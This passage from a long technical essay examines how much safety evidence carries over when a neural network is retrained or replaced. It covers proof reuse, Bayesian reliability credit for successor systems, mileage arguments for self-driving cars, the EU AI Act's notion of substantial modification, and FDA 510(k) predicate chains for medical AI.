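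Engineers have, however, built tools for parts of the job. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, describe a prototype for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera network detects an obstacle. They tag each piece of evidence in the safety case with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive", so an engineer planning a change can search for everything it might affect. They also turn some of the evidence into formulas that a computer can recheck with new values.

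In simplified form, one formula states that if a vehicle always stays at least its own braking distance behind another, it can't hit the vehicle in front when that one brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. This claim survives retraining because it holds whichever network falsely detects the obstacle and however often it does so. It would no longer apply in a new factory where vehicles follow more closely than that. Retraining could invalidate a claim about how often the network misses real obstacles, but moving to a new factory would not, at least if the new factory looked like the old one.

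Cheng and colleagues divide changes by how much work they cause. If all the evidence is still valid, the developer only updates the values in the safety case. If some of it has failed, the developer tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the old argument no longer fits the system at all, people have to rewrite it. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests even in the easiest case, because the original argument may have had gaps. They built a working prototype but did not measure how often it identified the right evidence.

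*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* describes the Evidential Tool Bus, software that produces a new timestamped assurance record each time a system is patched. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applies it to automated driving and notes that AMLAS does not cover automated maintenance of a safety case. These records make it much easier to find the evidence that needs checking, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence holds for the retrained network.

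### Reusing a mathematical proof

Mathematical proofs allow a much sharper answer about what a change affects. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, consider proofs that a network f gives a safe output for every input in some set:

for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out

They ask what part of such a proof a developer can reuse when the set of inputs grows or further training changes the weights slightly.

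A common proof method works through the network one layer at a time, calculating ranges, called state abstractions, that each layer's values can't leave. The proof succeeds if the last range lies inside D_out. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, which gives the developer some margin.

In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, a small network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the old proof uses a quick calculation to put one of its inner values between 0 and 12. When the inputs are allowed to reach 1.1, that range still holds, because an exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2. Everything in the proof that follows from the range holds too. The quick calculation gives an upper limit of 12.4, which is above the old one, because it wrongly assumes that two earlier values can both be at their highest at once.

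If the weights have changed, the computer checks that each new layer still produces results within its old range whenever its inputs are within theirs. Each check involves one layer, so many computers can share the work. If a layer fails, the developer can widen its range and see whether the results fall within the old range at some later layer. In the worst case, nothing can be reused and the whole network needs a new proof.

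A network abstraction is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the developer proves the simpler network safe and shows that its possible outputs also include all those of the updated network, the proof applies to both the original and the update.

The third reusable item is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. It is a number ℓ such that, for any two inputs,

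|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose outputs between −10 and 10 are safe, and an old proof shows that every output on the old inputs is between 1 and 8, which leaves an upper margin of 2. If the network's Lipschitz constant ℓ is 100 and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. Outputs on the new inputs therefore stay between −1 and 10, so the network is safe on them too, although no upper margin is guaranteed.

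Cheng and Yan use the constant for new inputs to an unchanged network, but the same margin can also cover a change in the weights if the effect of that change can be bounded. If the output of the updated network f′ never differs from the old network's by more than δ on the original inputs, it lies between 1 − δ and 8 + δ, which is safe if δ is at most 2.

Suppose the developer froze everything except the last layer. That layer takes 50 values, each between 0 and 4, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If further training changed none of these weights by more than 0.005, then

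δ ≤ 50 × 4 × 0.005 = 1

The new output lies between 0 and 9, and the old safety proof carries over after one line of arithmetic. The developer could not use this argument to allow the new inputs as well, because the two changes together might raise the output to 11.

Training from scratch gives no useful limit of this kind. If the last layer's weights could differ by 0.5, the same sum would allow the output to move by 100, fifty times the margin. Even that limit holds only if the 50 values mean the same thing in both networks. After training from scratch, the seventh value in one network need not correspond to the seventh value in the other, or to any value in it. A layer-by-layer comparison could fail even for two networks that compute exactly the same function, if their inner values are in a different order. The developer may well be able to prove the new network safe, but only with a new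 proof.

Cheng and Yan have in mind further training with a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, which limits how far the weights typically move at each step. But thousands of small steps can add up, so a developer who wants to rely on the change being small should measure the difference between the old and new weights after training.

### The one-tenth-scale vehicle

Cheng and Yan tested their method on a vehicle one-tenth the size of a car that followed a track using a camera. Its network converted each image of 224 by 224 pixels into a number between 0 and 1, which set the point to steer towards. They froze the early layers, which extract features from the image, and trained the remaining layers four more times, each time starting from the previous version. While the vehicle drove, they recorded any image whose features fell outside the ranges seen so far, and enlarged the set of inputs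 to match.

The safety property held in every case. For the enlarged inputs, the reused proofs took between 0.16 and 5.27 per cent as long as the original ones. For the changed weights, they took 4.19, 4.68, 8.52 and 37.52 per cent as long, and the original proof in the last case was already quick. The times for changed weights include only the slowest of several checks, as if all of them ran in parallel, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

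Cheng and Yan verified only the later layers of the network because the verification tools of the time couldn't handle the early ones. Freezing the early layers also meant that the verified part received the same inputs in every version. They proved that the output stayed within a set range, but an output in that range can still steer the vehicle towards the wrong point. The four updates were small and all turned out to be safe, so they can't show how the method performs when an update is dangerous.

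Researchers have since developed other ways to reuse verification work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes earlier programs that split a proof into cases for one network and reuse that split for a related network. The time such methods save is hard to predict. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a technique that reuses parts of proofs between different questions about the same network. Its success varied widely with the training method, and it sometimes slowed verification. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one.

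All these methods for changed networks use the old proof to find a new one faster, and a computer still checks the result against the new weights. They don't treat the old network's safety as evidence in itself, so in that respect they meet the demand for fresh assurance.

### When the unaffected parts are uncertain

The main objection to partial re-assurance appears in Picardi and colleagues' own paper. They accept that nobody may be able to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect a network. An analyst who marks a claim as unaffected is making that kind of prediction. If adding children's voices makes the recogniser worse at understanding adults with a regional accent, the analyst has no obvious reason to look for the problem, because nothing about those adults has changed.

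In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions use an altered piece of code, but a single weight in a neural network has no function to trace. *Towards Safe World Models* also warns that a network's successful adaptation to a new task is not evidence that the network is still safe after the update.

Freezing layers is the most direct reply. A frozen layer gives the same output for the same input, so evidence about that layer alone remains valid, and Picardi and colleagues think frozen portions may not need new assurance. But safety claims usually concern the network's final output, which also depends on the layers that changed. If the frozen layers still detect a child in the road but the new last layer gives that feature less weight, the car may no longer brake. Frozen layers help most when someone also limits the effect of the new ones, as in the calculation with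 the 50 weights.

Regression tests, which repeat the old system's tests on the new one, don't require anyone to predict what has changed. Lee and colleagues include them in a safety case pattern for systems that keep evolving, along with comparisons between versions, trends in incidents and records that link each result to a version. Repeating old tests usually takes little effort, so an analyst's belief that some are irrelevant is seldom a good reason to leave them out. If the tests are representative and independent, their results are new evidence, and under Ladkin and Littlewood's formula the new network earns as much credit for passing them as a network with no predecessor would. The tests can still miss faults that the old network didn't have.

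Monitors may catch some of these faults in service, but only after the network has received the dangerous input. Monitors from the old safety case check for broken assumptions about the system and its surroundings, so one that detects children's voices would not detect that the new recogniser has become worse at understanding adults. An alarm can also be hard to interpret. *Towards Safe World Models* cites a method that raises an alarm when a system's predictions disagree with what happens, which could indicate a poor model, a changed environment, a broken sensor or an attack. In the longer run, monitoring helps by supplying examples for the next round of training, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes, but the retrained network then needs assurance too.

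Partial re-assurance is easier to justify for the rest of the system than for the network itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that an updated component may need only local re-assurance if it keeps its interface contract, meaning what it promises to the rest of the system. For example, if fresh tests show that a new stop-sign detector meets all the old requirements, the developer should not have to test the brakes again.

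Re-assuring only the network works only if its contract includes everything that the rest of the system relies on. Paterson and colleagues' car sees each stop sign in many frames, so it has several chances to notice it. If the old detector missed 5 per cent of frames at random, the car would almost never miss a whole sign. A new detector could also miss 5 per cent of frames by missing one sign in twenty in every frame. Both would meet a contract that required 95 per cent detection averaged over all frames, but the second would send the car through junctions without stopping. The contract would have been incomplete from the start, and nobody would have noticed because the old detector's errors happened to be harmless. A developer who re-assures only the network should therefore check both how many errors it makes and how they are distributed, and test the whole system again if the distribution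 has changed.

### "Substantial modification" in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

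This definition does not depend on how similar the architecture is or how many weights change. A provider who describes planned retraining in the original assessment may be able to replace every weight without legally creating a new system. Some makers of medical devices can similarly have a plan for changes approved in advance. Extending an adult speech recogniser to children without such a plan would probably count as a substantial change, because it alters the intended purpose, even if the developer adjusted only the last layer.

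The line also affects who is responsible. datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that another company or user who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. A hospital that retrains a purchased network on its own patients' data could take on those obligations.

Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the definition. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, gives compliance dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Whatever the AI Office's guidelines contain, a provider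 who retrains a network without having planned to will have to find out whether the change affects compliance. For requirements such as accuracy and robustness, that means testing the new network before knowing whether the law requires a new assessment.

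## Whether a replacement can inherit its predecessor's record

Developers usually replace a network because they expect the new one to be better, so many people feel that the replacement deserves at least its predecessor's record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much credit that expectation can justify. Their analysis needs only one old system, whereas the model of several products from one process needs many. They had in mind cases like a nuclear plant that swaps one purpose-built protection system for another that does the same job.

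### What "no worse" can mean

Nobody knows either system's probability of failure on demand exactly, so the assessor has beliefs about pairs of values, X for the old system and Y for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues reduce "thought to be better" to one number, φ, which is the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old:

P(Y ≤ X) = φ

The French rule that a new transport system be "globally at least as good" makes a similar demand but doesn't specify the confidence required. The definition is weak because it compares only totals and leaves open how bad the new system is if it turns out to be worse. The paper mentions a different definition, left for later work, under which the new system is at least as likely as the old to have a failure probability below any given value.

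They then calculate the worst expected failure probability for the new system that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose first that the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and φ is 90 per cent. The worst case is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.10, because the assessor's beliefs allow a 10 per cent chance that the new system fails every time. If φ is 100 per cent, the worst case is 0.001, the same as for the old system.

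More realistically, the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. With φ still at 90 per cent, the new system's worst-case failure probability is 0.11 before testing. It drops to 0.0051 after ten failure-free tests and 0.00104 after 1,000, because a system that fails constantly would soon fail a test. But no number of failure-free tests can bring it below 0.001, because a cautious assessor can always suppose that the old system was exactly at that limit and the new one is exactly as good.

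To get a lower worst case, the assessor needs some belief that the old system was much better than 0.001. In one example the worst case reaches 0.000037 after 10,000 tests, but the assessor is 50 per cent confident that the old system was perfect, and nobody could be that confident about a perception network.

The last scenario gives the assessor a complete probability distribution for the old system, with an average of about 0.001. If the assessor's confidence in the improvement, φ, is 90 per cent, 100,000 failure-free tests support an expected failure probability of 0.000114. An ordinary calculation that ignores the old system reaches the same figure, as a bound with 99 per cent confidence, after about 40,000 tests. If the assessor is certain of the improvement, 100,000 tests support 0.000026, for which the ordinary calculation needs 175,000. The comparison is rough because an expected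 value is not a confidence bound, but it suggests that moderate belief in the improvement is of little use to a cautious assessor and that near-certainty can save a lot of testing.

### Borrowing the old system's distribution

Littlewood and colleagues prove that even when an assessor is certain the new system is no worse than the old one, it can be too optimistic to take the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and update it with the new system's tests. The method looks cautious because the prior assumes no improvement.

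In an invented example, the old system's failure probability is either 0.1 or 0.001, and the assessor considers these equally likely. The new system's failure probability is 0.01 if the old one's was 0.1, and 0.001 otherwise. The new system is therefore no worse than the old one, and may be ten times better. The table gives the new system's expected failure probability after a number of tests without failure, calculated from the prior borrowed from the old system (0.1 or 0.001) and from the correct prior (0.01 or 0.001).

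| Failure-free tests | Borrowed prior | Correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0268 | 0.0053 |
| 30 | 0.0051 | 0.0049 |
| 50 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |

Before any tests, the borrowed prior is very pessimistic. From the 31st test on, it is too optimistic, and after 50 tests it understates the expected failure probability by a factor of three.

A very bad system is easy to catch. One with a failure probability of 0.1, the bad case in the borrowed prior, has only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50 tests, so an assessor who uses that prior and sees 50 passes concludes that the system is almost certainly good. But the improvement lowered the bad case's failure probability to 0.01, and a system that fails that rarely has a 61 per cent chance of passing all 50. After those passes, an assessor using the correct prior would still give the bad case a probability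 of 39 per cent.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. In the scenario where improvement is certain and the new system has passed 100,000 tests without failure, the old system's distribution would give an expected failure probability of about 0.000009, roughly a third of the cautious figure of 0.000026. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the general point that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. The borrowed prior is conservative for an untested system but stops being so as failure-free tests accumulate.

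### Where confidence in an improvement comes from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on φ, although they thought it could be done. For a bug fix, they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value, since attempts to remove faults succeed more often than they make things worse. They would be more confident, but not certain, if engineers had added a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system, because the new part may meet its specification and still not do what the rest of the system needs.

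Retraining resembles neither case very closely. Fixing a bug leaves most of the code unchanged, but retraining from scratch replaces every weight. The best way to estimate φ is probably to compare the two networks directly. Suppose both process the same random sample of recorded drives and disagree about 20 hazards, with the new network right about 15 and the old one right about 5. An assessor who started with no opinion would then be almost 99 per cent confident that the new network makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

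Comparing the old and new networks on a sample of recorded drives gives evidence that is easy to gather and quite strong. It covers only the kinds of mistake that appear in the sample, though, and a fatal one may be far too rare to appear. The developer also has to avoid filling the sample with drives on which the old network is known to have failed, because this would favour the new one.

### The miles behind a driving record

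Self-driving cars make the problem acute, because the public expects very low accident rates and developers change the software often. The research organisation RAND published the best-known calculation about them in 2016. The usual formula for failure-free operation, applied at 95 per cent confidence to the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, gives the 275 million fatality-free miles already mentioned:

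−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

The American rate in 2024 was slightly higher, at 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles, and would lower the requirement to about 250 million miles. Smith (2018), a NASA engineer, quoted RAND's estimate in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to meet the original requirement.

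This all assumes that the car never changes. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that standard statistical methods treat any change to a system or its surroundings as invalidating the earlier evidence. If RAND's 100 cars received new software every three months, each version would drive about 5.5 million miles. Without a fatality, those miles would show only that the version's death rate is probably less than 50 times the human rate, and the next version would start again from zero miles. Driving 275 million miles between releases would take about 5,000 cars.

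The opposite policy is to add up the miles driven by all versions as if they were the same system. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues published their study of self-driving vehicles in 2020. That total, which spanned years of updates, was only about 7 per cent of the miles RAND's calculation requires.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) offer a limited defence of adding together the miles driven with successive versions of a car's neural networks. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay nearly constant while the networks change. They call this a first approximation, because a changed network makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

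They also studied 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. Forecasting them can help a company plan its testing, but the authors warn that a falling rate does not prove safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should.

### Partial credit for the old version's miles

The 2020 study allows a replacement partial credit for its predecessor's record, rather than all or none. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. This reduced the required mileage from 275 million to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers.

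Now suppose that the old version has driven those 69 million miles without a fatality and the company releases a new one. The further miles that the new version must drive, also without a fatality, depend on φ:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The formula behind these figures weighs three possibilities. As before, p is the human fatality rate per mile, g the goal of a hundredth of that, and c the prior confidence (here 90 per cent) that the old version met the goal. The old and new versions have driven a and b miles. To a close approximation, the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is

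w₁(1 − g)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [w₁(1 − g)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + w₂(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + w₃(1 − p)ᵇ]

The weight w₁ = c + φ − 1 applies to the case where both versions meet the goal, and w₂ = 1 − c to the case where both are just worse than human drivers. The remaining weight, w₃ = 1 − φ, applies to the case where the old version was practically flawless and the update made it worse.

With φ at 99 per cent, the weights are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The old version's 69 million miles reduce the second to 0.047 and barely change the others, so confidence in the new version is 93.9 per cent before it has driven. The new version must drive 19 million miles itself to reach 95 per cent. No number of miles by the old version can reduce the third weight, because a flawless old version would have produced the same clean record.

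With φ at 80 per cent, the third weight is 0.2 and dominates the calculation. Without any miles from the old version, the formula would require about 190 million miles from the new one, and the old record reduces that by only about a tenth. An assessor with 90 per cent confidence in the new version itself could ignore the old record and require only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a paradox. They point out that the two calculations start from different beliefs, and that being fairly sure the new car is no worse than a good one is weaker than being fairly sure it is good.

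Small doubts also add up over a series of releases. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure at each of twenty updates that the new version is no worse than the one before, the assessor can guarantee only 80 per cent confidence that the latest version is no worse than the first. By then, the first version's record provides very little evidence that the latest is safe. A company that updates its cars every month would reach twenty updates in less than two years. The miles driven by the versions in between would help, but doubts about later updates weaken that evidence too.

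The calculation works equally well for an unchanged car that moves to a second city, where φ is the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous. A new vehicle platform is harder because the sensors and brakes change as well as the software, and the assessor needs a value of φ that covers all of them together.

Every figure here also assumes that failures on different miles are independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. Failures are likely to be correlated in a fleet running a single software version, because an unusual road layout that causes one car to fail will probably do the same to the others.

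### When a better record lowers confidence

Under the formula, confidence in the new version first rises and then falls as the old version accumulates clean miles. With φ at 80 per cent, it peaks after about 360 million miles. Beyond that, further clean miles mainly suggest that the old version was extraordinarily good, and the assessor has never claimed that the new version would be that good.

An exceptionally good record may partly reflect a lucky random seed, so a retrained successor would probably be closer to the average.

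Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the effect by asking for a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new version is no worse *whatever* the old version's failure probability really was. More clean miles by the old version then never count against the new one. As they accumulate without limit, confidence that the new version meets the requirement approaches φ, even if it has not driven a mile. (This applies when φ is larger than the assessor's prior confidence that each version meets its goal.)

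Their main example is a system that keeps everything it had and gains an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent accidents, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Its failure probability therefore can't be higher unless the designers have made an error. Based on common experience, the authors consider such errors quite rare.

This argument doesn't apply to a retrained network, because its failures are not a subset of its predecessor's. In Jordan's photographs, more than a third of the images that one copy got wrong were ones another copy got right. A company that adds an emergency-braking monitor to an unchanged network therefore has a much stronger case for counting the miles driven before the update than one that retrains the network, even if both updates are equally good in practice.

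### Releasing in stages

A company that can't show a tiny accident rate in advance can make a weaker claim, such as 90 per cent confidence that its fleet will have no accident in the coming year. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, build a release strategy on such claims. Modest initial confidence justifies a small amount of driving, and if no accidents occur, confidence grows enough to justify more. They call the amount of future driving that stays within an accepted risk the "confidence horizon".

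The risk is greatest at the start, when it comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how safe the system is. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with airliners. If 90 per cent of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10 per cent have one in a hundred, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk on the next would be less than one in five million. The risk falls this fast because the bad models in this example have accidents so often. If nobody knew how often the bad models had accidents, the cautious estimate after 1,000 flights would be about one in 25,000.

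A similar calculation gives a confidence horizon. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a car's accidents are too rare to matter over the distances in question, and has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise. If it has driven n miles without an accident, the risk of one in the next m miles is at most

0.1 × [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

where q is the accident rate per mile that makes this expression largest. After 1,000 safe miles, the horizon is about 290 miles for a 1 per cent risk and 3,100 miles for a 5 per cent risk. Both grow in proportion to the miles already driven. A fleet of 100 cars that has had a safe year could therefore run for about three more years at 5 per cent risk. If the company tripled the fleet, it would use up the same horizon in one year.

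Bishop and colleagues consider the approach sound in the right circumstances, and it suits self-driving trucks in a mine better than robotaxis in a city. It also assumes that the system stays the same. An update raises the question of φ again, and unless the company has a good answer, it is prudent to run the new version in only a few cars at first, until its own horizon has been established.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues have argued that developers should keep revising a safety case as they learn from operation. They would use accidents and earlier warning signs, such as near misses, to estimate how safe the cars are and to find things to fix. The American standard UL 4600 for autonomous products takes this approach. Bishop and colleagues see their method as a mathematical version of the same idea. Warning signs are more common than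 deaths, so they can reveal a bad update sooner. But someone still has to establish how near misses relate to accidents, and an update could change that relationship.

### What the log has to record

A mileage total with a count of failures leaves out information that an assessor may need. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a self-driving car's planned movement or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They ask what happens if the log records a failure but not which type it was.

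Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after a single one. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, while one who takes it into account may need 10 trillion.

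The larger figure allows for the possibility, which the simple count leaves out, that good monitors almost never fail in one particular way. If the logged failure is of that kind, it is strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. If an assessor can't rule out that good monitors *never* fail that way, no number of correct decisions can restore the lost confidence.

These are worst cases with illustrative targets, and Salako and Muhammad don't translate them into crashes per mile. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 cars driving without a break would make 10 billion decisions in 12 days and 10 trillion in about 32 years. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates, and no company would go 32 years without one.

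A company that updates its software often may also be tempted to count selectively. After a fatal crash, a company will normally change the software, and the 2019 study notes that such a change could make the fatality data obsolete. The company can then attribute the crash to a version that no longer exists, while still advertising the millions of clean miles that version drove. An assessor who credits those miles to the new version should also count the crash, unless the company can show that the update removed its cause. That requires a log of which version was driving, what kind of failure occurred and in what conditions.

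## What approval by equivalence has done for medical AI

Industrial standards for proven-in-use components don't count similarity to a proven component as evidence, but American medical device law does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed well over a thousand AI products onto the market after their manufacturers compared them with older ones. Their later history is useful evidence of how approval by similarity works in practice, although the route was not designed as an experiment.

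### The 510(k) route

The route takes its name from a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer chooses a device that is already legally on the US market, known as the predicate, and argues that the new device is equivalent to it. DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart* sets out the questions that FDA reviewers then work through:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
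2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the new device is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
5. If they don't, did the manufacturer evaluate the differences by acceptable methods, and do the data show that the devices are equivalent?

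The FDA clears a device for sale if it is "substantially equivalent" to its predicate. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a lawyer's defence of the route, explains that this means the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate, despite any differences in technology. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and later devices can cite that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence about the device itself.

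Nearly all medical AI goes through 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's public list to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96 per cent) had taken this route. The list had grown to 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Suppose a manufacturer retrains an X-ray network from scratch and cites the version already on sale as the predicate. The intended use is the same. Whether the technology is the same depends on the level of detail compared, because the two technical descriptions may match word for word while every weight differs. A reviewer who stopped at the technology comparison could clear the new network on resemblance alone. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists performance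 testing as part of the comparison, along with intended use and technology, so the manufacturer should expect to submit test results for the new weights.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strong those results usually are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the public summaries of 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 53 per cent of the summaries described any part of a study, and six devices had a randomised trial. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Even if all 300 patients had the disease and the device missed none of them, that would show only that its miss rate is probably below 1 per cent. But the summaries leave out most of what manufacturers submit, so the FDA may have seen better evidence.

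### Where the chains of predicates lead

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, forming a chain. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the chains behind AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices originated from products without AI. In some radiology and haematology chains, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology.

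The pattern had hardly changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified the main predicates of 155 AI devices cleared that year. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 (35 per cent) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The true share without AI may be somewhat lower, because the FDA compiles its list by searching public documents for AI-related terms and acknowledges that it is incomplete.

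Changes of task are easiest to see in Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*. They examined all 98 AI devices for computer-assisted detection, diagnosis or triage in radiology that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) by October 2023, and followed each chain back to its start. The 25 devices that help with diagnosis all descend from two products, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. Some of the links are surprising:

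| What the predicate looks for | What the new device looks for |
|---|---|
| Bone fractures (OsteoDetect) | Breast cancer (Transpara) |
| Breast lesions (QuantX) | Lung nodules (Optellum) |
| Breast lesions (QuantX) | Prostate lesions (Avenda) |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound (Koios DS) | Coronary artery disease on ultrasound (EchoGo Pro) |
| Bone fractures (BoneView) | Collapsed lung (Critical Care) |

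Transpara then became the most popular predicate for later breast cancer detectors, so a whole family of them goes back to a fracture detector.

Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among the other 73 devices, most of which move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. But the triage devices all trace their approval back to a device built to detect strokes, and fewer than half of them concern the brain. They match that device only if triage counts as the same function regardless of the organ.

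These clearances can be legal because the FDA defines intended use broadly. One of its categories is software for "lesions suspicious of cancer", with no organ specified. But the step from fractures to tumours fails as a similarity argument, because the features the two devices share, such as marking suspicious areas on an image for a doctor, don't determine how many tumours the second one misses. Any good evidence that Transpara was safe must have come from tests of Transpara. The predicate served to place it in a legal category and indicate what kinds of test to run.

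A manufacturer that retrains its own product has a much closer predicate. In Almarie and colleagues' sample, 20 of the 159 devices cleared through 510(k) used a shorter version of the process, which the FDA reserves for manufacturers changing their own devices. The chains with odd jumps are therefore a poor guide to how the FDA treats a retrained network, but they show how loosely it can interpret "equivalent".

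### Drift from one device to the next

A chain can also lose performance without changing its task. Suppose the first device misses a fraction m₀ of cases and each new device may miss up to d more than its own predicate. After n steps the miss rate can reach

mₙ = m₀ + n × d

If the first device misses 1 per cent of cases and each new device may miss up to 0.5 percentage points more than the one before it, the miss rate can reach 6 per cent after ten steps, even though every device passed its comparison. If each device instead had to be within 0.5 points of the first one, the miss rate could never exceed 1.5 per cent.

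Shapiro's standard of "at least as safe" permits no deliberate allowance for lower safety. But a test of a few hundred patients can't distinguish a miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent, so a slightly less safe device can still pass. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to improve their products, and some chains probably get better. None of the three studies of predicates measured miss rates along a chain, so the extent of this drift in medical AI is unknown.

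Drift is limited for now because the chains of predicates are still young. Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and at that pace ten steps would take about 22 years. The chains that start from the breast and fracture products go back only to 2017 and 2018. But some chains have already changed task, which makes drift harder to detect, because "no worse than the predicate" has no clear meaning when one device detects fractures and the other detects tumours.

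The FDA has done fairly little to rule out old predicates. By law, a device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated, but age alone doesn't disqualify it. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. In 2023 it drafted advice to choose predicates that perform as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Another draft, *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification*, lists a newly identified or increased risk in the predicate as one reason a new device may need clinical data. FDA guidance isn't binding, so both drafts are weaker than the European rail rule that a reference system must still qualify for approval.

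### What recalls can show

If comparison with a predicate let many bad devices through, it might show up in recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and delays or loss of function caused another 44.

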